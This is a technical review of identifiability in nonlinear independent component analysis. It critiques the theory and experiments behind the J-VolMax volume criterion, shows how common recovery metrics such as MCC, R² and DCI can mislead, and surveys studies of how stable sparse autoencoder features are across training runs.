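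Another approach is to link the excess training loss directly to the recovery error, without going through the parameters. Jiang (2026) does this in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* for methods that use an auxiliary variable. According to Jiang, the number of samples needed for an error of ε then grows as 1/ε², whereas an argument through the parameters would give 1/ε⁴. J-VolMax has no auxiliary variable, so this result does not directly apply to it.

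The second theorem has a further gap between slopes and values. At each of the N points, the lemma can show that J_h is a scaled permutation. Nguyen and Fu conclude that the codes of all these points come from the same component-wise function, but slopes at separate points do not imply this. Consider

h(s) = (s₁ + 0.1·cos(2πs₂), s₂).

Its Jacobian is the identity matrix whenever s₂ is 0 or ½, yet a lamp at 0.3 has the code 0.4 when s₂ is 0 and 0.2 when s₂ is ½. The theorem also assumes that the volume is optimal throughout the neighbourhoods, but the rows need not be scattered there, and without scattering an optimal volume does not imply an unmixed code. For now, only the first theorem offers a guarantee, and it requires the restriction on its weights.

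### ReLU networks and the loss used in training

The proof assumes smooth functions, but the encoders and decoders in Nguyen and Fu's simulations are ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. The Jacobian of such a network jumps at the boundaries between its affine regions, so the continuity step does not apply. A ReLU network can represent the max–min map exactly, since max(s₁, s₂) = s₂ + ReLU(s₁ − s₂).

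If the true mixing function is also piecewise affine, exact reconstruction can replace continuity in the proof. Suppose J_h is a scaled permutation in every region. The affine maps of two neighbouring regions must agree along their shared boundary, so their permutations can differ only by a swap of two components. Such a swap reverses orientation, as a mirror does, so h folds along the boundary and gives two scenes the same code. Exact reconstruction rules this out. If the true function is curved, however, a finite ReLU network can only approximate it, so neither argument applies.

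Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiability of Potentially Degenerate Gaussian Mixture Models With Piecewise Affine Mixing*, prove identifiability results for piecewise affine mixing functions with components that may depend on each other. They assume that the components follow a mixture of Gaussians, some of which may be degenerate (confined to fewer than d dimensions). J-VolMax makes no such assumption, so these results do not fill the gap in its theory.

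The ReLU decoder also affects training. Within a region, a small change in the code leaves the decoder's Jacobian unchanged, so the volume and norm terms of the loss have zero gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters almost everywhere. These terms update the decoder, and the encoder changes only through the reconstruction error.

A more serious difference is that the theorem limits influence by bounding the L1 norm of each row of the Jacobian separately, while Nguyen and Fu's training loss penalises the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Under the loss, small rows can offset a large one, so the two versions can select different components even on data that satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

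For example, suppose a linear mixture of the lamp and object positions has twelve features. Four each respond to only one position, with rows (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The other eight have rows (±½, ±½), with each combination of signs occurring twice. The convex hull of the rows is the whole L1 ball, so the diverse-influence condition holds.

| | Lamp and object as the code | Sum and difference as the code |
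|---|---|---|
| largest L1 norm of a row | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| sum of the L1 norms of all rows | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The two codes in the table differ by a rotation, so their decoders have equal volumes. The first code is better under a bound on each row, because its largest row is smaller, but the second is better under a penalty on the total. A network that minimised the printed loss perfectly would therefore learn the sum and difference of the positions instead of the positions. Good results with this loss are evidence about a related method and do not directly test the theorem.

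Training may also stop far from the global optimum, as Jiang's experiments illustrate. The theory predicts that the recovery error falls as 1/√n with n training samples, so ten times as much data should reduce it by 68%. Jiang tested 15 configurations. In the first configuration where the error fell, it scaled as n^−0.0014, a reduction of about 0.3% for ten times the data. Jiang attributes the discrepancy to training with a finite number of gradient steps, and reports that diagnostic experiments agreed with the theory when the conditions for optimisation were favourable.

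## How recovery is scored and where the scores mislead

Training may stop short of the optimum, so only an experiment can show whether it recovers the components. Researchers generate data from known components, train an autoencoder on the data alone, and compare its code with the true values. Component-wise identifiability guarantees the components only up to order and rescaling, so a good score should not depend on either. It should also drop when a coordinate of the code mixes components. The common scores fail one or the other of these requirements on some data.

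### Correlation and prediction after matching

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear independent component analysis and related problems. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on a disentanglement score called DCI. Computing MCC takes three steps:

1. Correlate every true component with every code coordinate, and ignore the signs.
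2. Pair each component with one coordinate so that the total correlation is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.
3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. The choice matters because the theorem of Nguyen and Fu allows each recovered component to be a nonlinear rescaling of the true one. If the code for a standard Gaussian component is its cube, recovery is perfect and the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.77. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes MCC as unaffected by component-wise transformations, but with Pearson correlation this is true only of linear ones.

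R² is the share of a component's variance that a regression explains. Nguyen and Fu use kernel ridge regression to fit a flexible curve to each matched pair, then compute R² on held-out data. This version allows for curved scales, so it suits component-wise recovery. Other papers predict each component from the whole code with a linear regression, which tests only for recovery up to a linear map. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses this linear R², and uses MCC for the stronger grade of recovery.

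### A mixed code with a high score

Suppose the lamp and object positions, s₁ and s₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. In the code (s₁ + ½s₂, s₂ + ½s₁), each coordinate mixes both positions. Joshi and colleagues derive the correlations for mixtures of this kind. For this code, each coordinate's correlation with its matched component is (1 + r/2)/√(1.25 + r), and its correlation with the other component is (½ + r)/√(1.25 + r). The R² values below assume Gaussian components.

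| | Pure code, r = 0 | Mixed code, r = 0 | Pure code, r = 0.8 | Mixed code, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matched correlation (MCC) | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.98 |
| unmatched correlation | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| matched R² | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.96 |
| R² from the whole code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixing is the same in both cases, but MCC rises with the correlation. When the lamp and the object usually move together, adding half of the object's position to the lamp's position makes little difference. Even when the two positions are uncorrelated, the mixed code scores higher than the pure but cubed code does under Pearson correlation.

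Regressing each latent component on the whole code gives an R² that cannot detect the mixing, because the regression can undo it. For example, s₁ equals 4/3 of the first coordinate minus 2/3 of the second.

A high matched R² means that one can predict a component well from its coordinate, but the coordinate may also depend on other components. If the lamp's position s₁ and the object's position s₂ are independent, the coordinate s₁ + 0.1s₂ has an R² of 0.99 with the lamp's position, yet it changes whenever the object moves. For a smooth code, only an R² of exactly 1 would rule this out. If the coordinate depended on the object at all, one could move the lamp slightly and shift the object to keep the coordinate the same, so the coordinate could not determine the lamp's position.

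With few components, MCC is also high even for a code that mixes them. If a code rotates two uncorrelated, standardised components by a random angle, its MCC is 0.90 on average and never below 0.71. With many components, averaging can hide a failure to recover a few of them. If a code recovers eight of ten independent components perfectly and rotates the other two by a random angle, its MCC is 0.98 on average.

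*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that common disentanglement scores can miss mixing between two correlated components, partly because the scores average over many other components. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) takes a high mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to mean that the components were recovered, even though its true components are highly correlated.

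The problem also affects the tests of the volume criterion. In two of their three synthetic data sets, Nguyen and Fu draw Gaussian components with a random covariance matrix. With two components, the correlation between them exceeds 0.71 in absolute value half of the time. They report only average scores for these data, though they show the full matrix of R² values for a gene simulation.

### Reading the unmatched scores

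The full matrix contains the score of every component with every coordinate. Unmatched entries can be large even when the code is not mixed. If the lamp and the object are correlated at r = 0.8, a coordinate that encodes only the lamp also has a correlation of 0.80 with the object.

Small unmatched correlations can be misleading too. When two true components have correlation r = 0.8, the code (s₁ − ½s₂, s₂ − ½s₁) mixes them, yet it has matched correlations of 0.89 and unmatched correlations of only 0.45. A code that separates the components would have unmatched correlations of 0.80. It is therefore more useful to compare the code's correlation matrix with the correlations among the true components. If each coordinate is a linear rescaling of one component, the two matrices agree up to order and sign, so entries that are either larger or smaller than expected are a warning that the components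 have not been recovered in this way.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, 2025) observed the same effect in simulations with three latent components that influence one another. A well-trained coordinate had an R² of 0.998 with its own component, and 0.75 and 0.80 with the other two. They then mixed the other components into it. Its R² with its own component was still 0.94, while the other two values fell to 0.54 and 0.66. Someone looking for low R² with the other components might have preferred the corrupted version.

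T-MEX is a score based on conditional independence. For each coordinate and component, it tests whether the coordinate still depends on that component given the values of all the other components. The score counts the results that contradict the expected pattern, so lower is better. It averaged 0.12 for the well-trained coordinate, close to the 0.1 that false alarms alone would produce, and 2.00 for the corrupted one. But each test gives only a yes or no, so with enough data, a coordinate with only a trace of the object is penalised as much as one that is an equal mixture.

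Gresele and colleagues use a nonlinear Amari metric, which does not depend on the correlation between components. It compares the Jacobians of the true mixing function and the learned encoder. In the example above, the product of these Jacobians has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1) whatever r is, while component-wise recovery would give exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The metric tests for something close to the volume theorem's conclusion, but it requires the true mixing function, which is available only in simulations.

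### Disentanglement scores

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, one trains a model, called a probe, to predict each component from the whole code, and records how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate helps predict only one component, and completeness is high when the prediction of each component relies on only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

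A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, which are first scaled to sum to 1. The base of the logarithm is chosen so that equal importances give an entropy of 1. In the worked example, a linear probe gives the first coordinate twice as much importance for the lamp as for the object. The shares are ⅔ and ⅓, so the score is 0.08 at any correlation between −1 and 1. The code (s₁ + 0.1s₂, s₂ + 0.1s₁) mixes the components much less but still scores only 0.56, while its MCC is 0.995 when the components are independent.

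*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connects these scores to the grades of identifiability. Recovery is component-wise if the code has d coordinates, all three scores are 1, and a coordinate's importance is zero only when the probe ignores it. If the probe is also linear, only the order and signs of the standardised components remain unknown. On its own, perfect informativeness with a linear probe establishes only linear recovery.

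Nonlinear probes can also produce misleading scores. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) reports that DCI with decision trees is highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth, and that some earlier work did not tune them. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) warns that probes can overfit when there are too few samples, which makes a code look more informative than it is.

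Two other common scores, the mutual information gap (MIG) and separated attribute predictability (SAP), measure how much more informative the best coordinate is about a component than the second best. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* points out that both scores penalise spreading one component over several coordinates, whereas DCI disentanglement penalises mixing several components in one coordinate. If a code contains two copies of a coordinate that depends only on the lamp, the MIG for the lamp is zero, although each copy is safe to interpret.

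*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) tested recovery scores on codes that became gradually more mixed without losing information. Scores computed by holding one component fixed and checking which coordinates stay constant remained high throughout. Some others fell to zero as soon as a coordinate depended on two components, so slight and complete mixing received the same score.

### The 2026 study of identifiability metrics

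Joshi and colleagues built codes directly from known components instead of training encoders, so any wrong score came from the metric. Most tests used 1,000 samples and five components, with results averaged over five random seeds. They focused on MCC, R² from the whole code and DCI disentanglement, and ran MIG, T-MEX and others in supplementary tests.

The components were independent, correlated or linked by exact equations. For example, the voltage across a resistor is the product of current and resistance, so a code that contains those two loses no information by leaving out the voltage. The codes were pure, linearly mixed, too short, too long or random.

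| Code | What a correct score would indicate | Score given |
|---|---|---|
| linear mixture of strongly correlated components | mixing | MCC up to 0.97 |
| one of ten independent components, nine missing | nine components lost | MCC 1.0 |
| each component spread over two coordinates | all components recoverable | MCC about 0.85 |
| each component spread over ten coordinates | all components recoverable | MCC about 0.65 |
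| linear mixture, 1.5 coordinates per component | mixing | DCI disentanglement about 0.42 |
| linear mixture, ten coordinates per component | mixing | DCI disentanglement about 0.80 |
| random numbers, one coordinate per two samples | nothing recovered | MCC 0.83 |

A code that loses nine components scores 1.0 because their MCC averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by the number of true components would give 0.1. They prove that DCI disentanglement also approaches 1 in this situation as the sample grows, but in one of their experiments it falls steadily as components disappear. R² falls when independent components are missing and stays near 1 when the only missing component is a function of one other, but none of the scores showed that a component like the voltage was redundant.

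Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of coordinates, m, exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, n. Their own formula for the score of a random code, roughly √(2 ln m / n), does not justify a cutoff based on a fixed ratio. It gives 0.21 for 10 coordinates and 100 samples, but 0.02 for 4,096 coordinates and 40,960 samples, which is the same ratio. The formula also underestimates the scores they observed in small samples. They also suggest computing every score for a random code of the same size, which is safer because it needs no formula.

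For correlated components they recommend R², the most robust of the three main scores. But their R² uses the whole code, so it would be 1 for the mixed code above at any correlation. Following this advice means testing for linear recovery but no longer testing whether single coordinates are pure. They also consider all three scores reliable when the components are independent and the code has the right number of coordinates. Even then, an MCC of 0.9 is compatible with substantial mixing, as the random rotations show.

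### Comparing numbers across papers

Scores with the same name often measure different things. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses Spearman correlation and multiplies the result by 100. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) first uses a small neural network to make the relationship within each matched pair closer to linear, then computes the correlation on separate data.

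*Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) distinguishes strong MCC, computed on the coordinates as they are, from weak MCC, computed after the best linear transformation of the code. At r = 0, the worked example has a strong MCC of 0.89 and a weak MCC of 1. Some papers, including work on sparse autoencoders, also compute MCC between two training runs, which gives a score of 1 when both runs learn the same mixed code.

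R² and correlation are also on different scales. A correlation of 0.89 and an R² of 0.80 can describe the same straight-line relationship, so the lower number does not mean worse recovery.

Average scores from two papers can be compared only if the papers used the same data, number of components and version of the score. Within one experiment, an autoencoder trained without the extra criterion is a more useful baseline than zero, because it shows how high the score is on those data without that criterion. To judge whether a single coordinate captures only one true component, a reader also needs the full score matrix and the correlations among the true components.

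## Experiments on data whose components are known

Nguyen and Fu tested the volume criterion on synthetic mixtures and on simulated gene readings, where they could compare the code with the true components. They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, whose true components are unknown.

### Training with penalties instead of constraints

Training cannot enforce the two constraints of J-VolMax exactly, so Nguyen and Fu replace both with penalties. For each observation x, the loss is

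‖x − f̂(ĝ(x))‖² − λ_vol(t) · log det(JᵀJ) + λ_norm · c(t),

where J is the decoder's Jacobian and t counts epochs, or passes through the training data. Training minimises the average of this loss.

The weight of the volume term, λ_vol(t), rises linearly from zero to its full value during a warm-up period, because the log-determinant can grow out of control in an untrained network. During this period, c(t) is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of J, so the network learns to reconstruct while the penalty keeps its Jacobian small.

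After the warm-up, c(t) becomes ln(1 + eᶻ), where z is the amount by which that sum exceeds a limit C. This function is close to zero when the sum is well below C and close to z when the sum is well above it. C is therefore a soft limit, which the network can exceed if the gain in volume outweighs the penalty. Nguyen and Fu set C to the average of the sum over the last ten warm-up epochs.

The two weights largely determine this average. Shrinking the code increases both the volume and the entries of J, and during the warm-up the two effects balance when the sum of absolute entries averages 2d·λ_vol(t)/λ_norm. The synthetic tests use final weights of 10⁻⁴ for both, so with five components the average sum at balance is 10 at the end of the warm-up, or about 0.17 per feature with 60 features.

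### The cost of the log-determinant

Nguyen and Fu measured how long each method takes to compute its gradients, on random-network mixtures with three components and 40 features.

| Method | Gradient time per epoch | R² |
|---|---|---|
| volume, with the log-determinant | 31.3 ms | 0.94 |
| volume, with the trace surrogate | 24.9 ms | 0.91 |
| sparse Jacobian | 19.0 ms | 0.79 |
| plain autoencoder | 6.9 ms | 0.63 |

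The trace surrogate replaces the log-determinant with the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of columns of J. It saves a fifth of the time and loses little accuracy here, but it does not measure volume, and the theorem does not cover it. In the three-pixel camera, the columns (1, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 1) have a squared distance of 26. Reversing the sign of the second code coordinate changes this to 2, while the volume remains 3. The surrogate also gives a high score to two columns that point in opposite directions, although their volume is zero.

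Nguyen and Fu list the log-determinant as a limitation and say it takes on the order of m³ operations, against m² for the surrogate. But JᵀJ is only a d-by-d matrix. Once J is available, computing JᵀJ takes about md² operations and its determinant about d³, which is little computation when d is small. Computing J takes more, and training has to do it at every observation.

Timilsina and colleagues consider the full Jacobian J impractical to compute for images, because the usual backward method takes one pass through the network per pixel value. Instead, they multiply the transposed Jacobian by a few random vectors and estimate the quantities they need from the results. Their penalty concerns the angle between content and style and contains no log-determinant, so it is not a version of J-VolMax that needs less computation. If the latent code has few components, a forward method can compute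 J one column at a time, taking ten passes for ten components.

### Three kinds of synthetic mixture

Nguyen and Fu generated 30,000 samples for each data set, trained on 90% of them and computed the scores on the rest. Training lasted 200 epochs, including 20 of warm-up. They used two to five components with 30 to 60 features and repeated every test ten times.

The linear mixture is x = As, where s is Gaussian with a random covariance matrix, so the components depend on each other. Nguyen and Fu scattered the rows of A by drawing random points from a large Euclidean ball and projecting them onto a weighted L1 ball.

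The cosine mixture starts from the same kind of linear mixture, z = As, and distorts each feature separately to give xᵢ = zᵢ + a·cos(zᵢ), with a between 0.5 and 1. This multiplies row i of the Jacobian by 1 − a·sin(zᵢ). Nguyen and Fu note that the rows stay approximately scattered if a is small enough, but the values of a used here are not very small. At a = 0.75, the multiplier ranges from 0.25 to 1.75. In the earlier example, multiplying some features by three changed which components had the largest volume.

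In the third kind, each feature is the output of a random neural network, and each component is uniform between −1 and 1. For half of the features, Nguyen and Fu picked one component at random and scaled down the others by a factor of 500 to 1,000, so each of these features responds almost entirely to one component. The other features can respond to all the components.

Nguyen and Fu designed these mixtures to satisfy the diverse-influence condition approximately, though they had less control over the random networks. At d = 5, a Jacobian without zeros must have at least 160 rows to satisfy the condition exactly, or 80 if the negative of every row also counts. These data sets have only 60 features, so either the Jacobians contain zeros or the condition holds only approximately. The linear mixture may well contain zeros, since projecting a point onto an L1 ball often sets its smaller entries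 to zero.

The features that follow one component do not guarantee scattering in the random networks either. If all weights are of similar size, the row for a feature that responds to five components has about five times the L1 norm of the row for a feature that responds to one. The bound then has to fit the larger rows, so the nearly pure features lie far inside it. Good scores on these data therefore suggest that the method works despite some violation of its condition, which the theorem does not guarantee.

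### Scores against three baselines

The baselines are a plain autoencoder, one with a penalty on the L1 norm of the Jacobian (sparse), and one with Gresele and colleagues' penalty on non-orthogonal Jacobian columns. The scores below are the nonlinear R² of matched pairs, averaged over ten trials.

| Mixture | d, m | Volume | Sparse | Orthogonal | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 2, 30 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
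| linear | 5, 60 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| cosine | 2, 30 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| cosine | 5, 60 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| random networks | 2, 30 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| random networks | 5, 60 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The volume method has the highest average R² in every setting, including those with three and four components. Its R² ranges from 0.87 to 0.99 and its MCC from 0.92 to 0.99. Its advantage is large for five components but small for two, where even a plain autoencoder reaches 0.88 on the linear mixture. On random networks with d = 5, the volume method leads the sparse one by 0.27. The standard deviations across trials are 0.11 for the volume method and 0.09 for the sparse one, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap.

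However, the volume method does not recover the components well in every run. On the linear mixture with two components, its R² averages 0.92 over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no trial can score above 1, at least one must have scored below 0.7. The same is true of the random networks with two components. Someone with real data would not know whether their own run was one of the poor ones.

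The sparse baseline might do better if its loss fixed the scale of the code. As the loss is written, the network can reduce the penalty by making the code larger, which shrinks every derivative without removing any influence. The volume term in J-VolMax prevents this.

The comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, which is to apply linear independent component analysis to the codes of a plain autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues did this, tuning only the autoencoders' weight decay, and on average it did better than the specialised disentanglement models they compared it with. Linear independent component analysis cannot separate the Gaussian components of the linear and cosine mixtures, but it might improve the plain autoencoder's scores on the random networks, whose components are uniform.

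### Fewer observed features

Nguyen and Fu also varied the number of features for random networks with three components.

| Features m | Volume | Sparse | Orthogonal | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

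The volume method's R² falls steadily, and at m = 5 and m = 3 it is close to that of the plain autoencoder. This agrees with the theory, since the condition as worded requires at least 2d features, or six here. The sparse method leads by 0.14 at m = 5 but by only 0.04 at m = 10, where the standard deviations are 0.17 and 0.12.

Half of the features in this test each follow a single component, so reducing the total number of features, m, from 40 to 10 also reduces the number of these single-component features from 20 to five. If each one's component is chosen independently at random, the chance that all three components have at least one such feature falls from over 99% to 62%. At m = 5 there are only two of these features, so at least one component has none. Having fewer of them may explain part of the decline, and a test that kept their number fixed would separate this effect from that of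 reducing m. The construction also does not ensure that a random network with three outputs is one-to-one, which may be why every method does poorly at m = 3.

The top row also shows how much a ten-trial average can vary. It uses the same setting as the main comparison, three components and 40 features, but the sparse method scored 0.80 in the top row and 0.71 in the main comparison. The volume method scored 0.90 both times, so its lead was 0.10 in the top row and 0.19 in the main comparison.

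### Simulated gene readings

Nguyen and Fu ran a more realistic test using SERGIO, a program that simulates gene expression in single cells. The components are the messenger RNA (mRNA) levels of five transcription factors, and the observed features are the expression levels of 178 genes. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) also uses SERGIO and describes SERGIO's model as stochastic differential equations with Hill-type responses, in which a regulator's effect levels off as its amount increases.

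Nguyen and Fu took mouse regulatory links from TRRUST, a curated database of experimentally supported links, and selected the five factors that regulate the most genes. They gave activating links strengths between 1.5 and 1.8, and repressing links strengths between −1.8 and −1.5. To imitate unintended interactions, they added weaker links with random signs and strengths of 0.1 to 1.0. They simulated 20,000 cells of one type and trained for 4,000 epochs, with 1,000 of warm-up.

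Averaged over ten trials, the volume method had an MCC near 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparse method and 0.57 for the plain autoencoder. Each of the volume method's coordinates had an R² near 1 with one factor and near 0 with the others. The sparse method partly separated two of the five factors. Nguyen and Fu report no result for the orthogonal method on these data.

Nguyen and Fu could not impose the diverse-influence condition here, but several features of the design favour it. Some factors influence many genes, and the data contain both activation and repression. The main links are on average three times as strong as the added ones. Some genes also have only one main regulator. Nguyen and Fu kept just 30% of these genes to make the task harder, but the remaining ones help to separate the factors.

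The near-zero scores for unmatched pairs also imply that the factors in the simulated cells varied almost independently, because correlated factors would have produced higher scores. The gene study therefore does not test whether the method can recover dependent components.

The linear and cosine mixtures have dependent components, but their mixing functions are simple (the cosine mixture is post-nonlinear). None of the scored tests combines clearly dependent components with a more general nonlinear mixing function, which is the case where the theorem goes furthest beyond earlier results.

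In SERGIO's simulated cells, a factor's mRNA level drives its target genes. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) warns that in real cells mRNA may be a poor guide to a factor's activity, which is not directly measured. A code could therefore track the activity correctly and still correlate poorly with the measured mRNA. Even perfect recovery does not determine the order of the components, so a biologist would need outside information to match each coordinate to a factor.

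### Handwritten digits

The MNIST trial has no recovery score because nobody knows the true components of handwritten digits. Nguyen and Fu trained convolutional networks with a ten-number code on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They maximised log det(JᵀJ + τI), where J is the Jacobian, τ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix, to keep the logarithm finite when the Jacobian nearly loses rank. Vu Thanh and Gillis do the same in linear factorisation. With the added term, a coordinate that has no influence on the image lowers the objective by only a finite amount, whereas it would send the original objective to minus infinity.

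Nguyen and Fu changed one code coordinate at a time, by up to four standard deviations in each direction, and decoded the results. They show four examples, each with ten starting images of one digit. Raising one coordinate made a 3 look more like a 9, and raising another made a 5 look more like a 4. Lowering a third made a 0 look more like a 6, and lowering a fourth made a 2 look more like a 0.

Other coordinates had no clear meaning, and some changes distorted the images so much that they no longer looked like handwriting. Nguyen and Fu suspect that the architecture and the optimisation were unsuited to images. The size of the changes may also have contributed. Only about one in 16,000 values from a normal distribution lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, so a decoder is trained on few or no examples that far out.

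The four examples show that some coordinates affect the digit consistently across images, but not that those coordinates are true components. There is also no plain autoencoder for comparison. Images of different digits may form separate clusters, and a coordinate need not keep the same meaning across clusters.

### Tuning, the number of components and larger tests

Nguyen and Fu chose the penalty weights of all the methods on separate validation data with known components. This makes the comparison fairer, but a researcher with real data has no such validation set. They could also choose from 16 settings for the volume method, which has two weights with four possible values each, but only four for the sparse method, which has one weight.

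The weight can greatly affect the score. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) reports this for a different method, which penalises the Jacobian to make it sparse. That method's MCC was 0.87 with a weight of 1, but 0.70 with 0.01 and 0.68 with 10. Nguyen and Fu do not report a similar test for J-VolMax, so it is unclear how much its scores depend on tuning the weight using the known components.

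In every scored test, the code also had exactly as many coordinates as there were true components. If the code has one too many, the encoder can give the extra coordinate the same value for every observation while the decoder still responds strongly to small changes in it. This response does not harm reconstruction, because the coordinate never changes in the data, but it adds to the Jacobian volume, so a coordinate that contains no information can increase the criterion. The response also uses up part of the bound on influence, which can affect how the other components are arranged. This might be one reason for the unclear coordinates in the MNIST trial, where Nguyen and Fu had to choose the length of the code without knowing the number of components.

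Five components is also a small number. In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, the sparse method's MCC fell from 0.80 with 8 components to 0.68 with 12 and 0.61 with 18, with all other settings the same. Manring and Huang kept MCC above 0.9 with 25 Laplace components, using their method for kinked densities. They discuss J-VolMax and say its Jacobian penalty takes a lot of computation, but they did not run it.

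Their experiments also suggest that the type of network should be tested separately. With five components, replacing the smooth activation function tanh with leaky ReLU, which has a kink, reduced their method's average MCC from 0.944 to 0.143 on one mixture. Their theory requires smooth networks, so we would expect a large drop. Nguyen and Fu used ReLU networks in all of their tests, although the theory of J-VolMax does not cover these networks either.

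Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (*DSReg*, October 2026) reported better recovery of single components in tests that included learned visual encoders and external rendering programs. Their method starts from a code that is already correct up to a rotation, and chooses the rotation that leaves the fewest influences of components on features. Its guarantee requires every component to affect a different set of features, so it does not apply when every component affects every feature. J-VolMax can handle that case in principle.

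## Observations of features in trained networks

The designers of the simulations could score recovery because they had generated the components themselves. Nobody has a list of true components for a trained language model. Researchers can instead repeat the training and see whether the same features return, compare features with concepts that they have labelled, or change a feature and record what the network does.

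Most of this work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to which the volume theorem does not apply. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. Tests of the two vectors can give different results.

### Training twice with different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

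For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared. Training more SAEs on the smaller model only slowly reduced the proportion of features without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space, the best of 33,000 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15. But the threshold allows an angle of 45 degrees. The sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so an equal mixture of two features could barely pass as a match for either. Most shared features probably match more closely than that, since the similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster.

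There is no reason to prefer one seed over another, so the training procedure does not determine a single set of features. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function, which has many local optima. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a unique best dictionary that no run reached. Either way, a feature in one SAE may be absent from another trained with a different seed.

A feature can have a convincing description and still not recur in another run. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted which passages activate the feature. Features that recurred in more runs had better scores on average, but some that did not recur also scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other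 run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of letters inside longer words.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

Comparing two runs shows only whether a feature recurred. To estimate how often each feature recurs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Each SAE had 16,384 features and could use 64 at a time. About 52% of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

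The average feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the other runs, well above the 42% for Pythia-160M. Part of the difference may come from the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. Their dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction to measure their contribution. Unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Removing them still worsened the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to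 phrases and broader groups of meanings. A feature with little effect on average prediction loss could still matter to someone looking for a rare failure, because the average is a poor guide to rare behaviour.

The decoder vectors of the unstable features occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable features, and the main directions from one run also explained the unstable features of other runs well. Some of this overlap between runs would be expected by chance, because the unstable features occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would explain about 60% of their variance.

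Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how such a pattern can arise. They generated activations by combining 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, eight at a time. Twenty of the directions lay in the same plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but divided it differently. In that case a researcher can trust the plane but not the individual directions in it, as with a rotated code. The simulation doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

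The type of SAE affects stability too.

| SAE on GPT-2 | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

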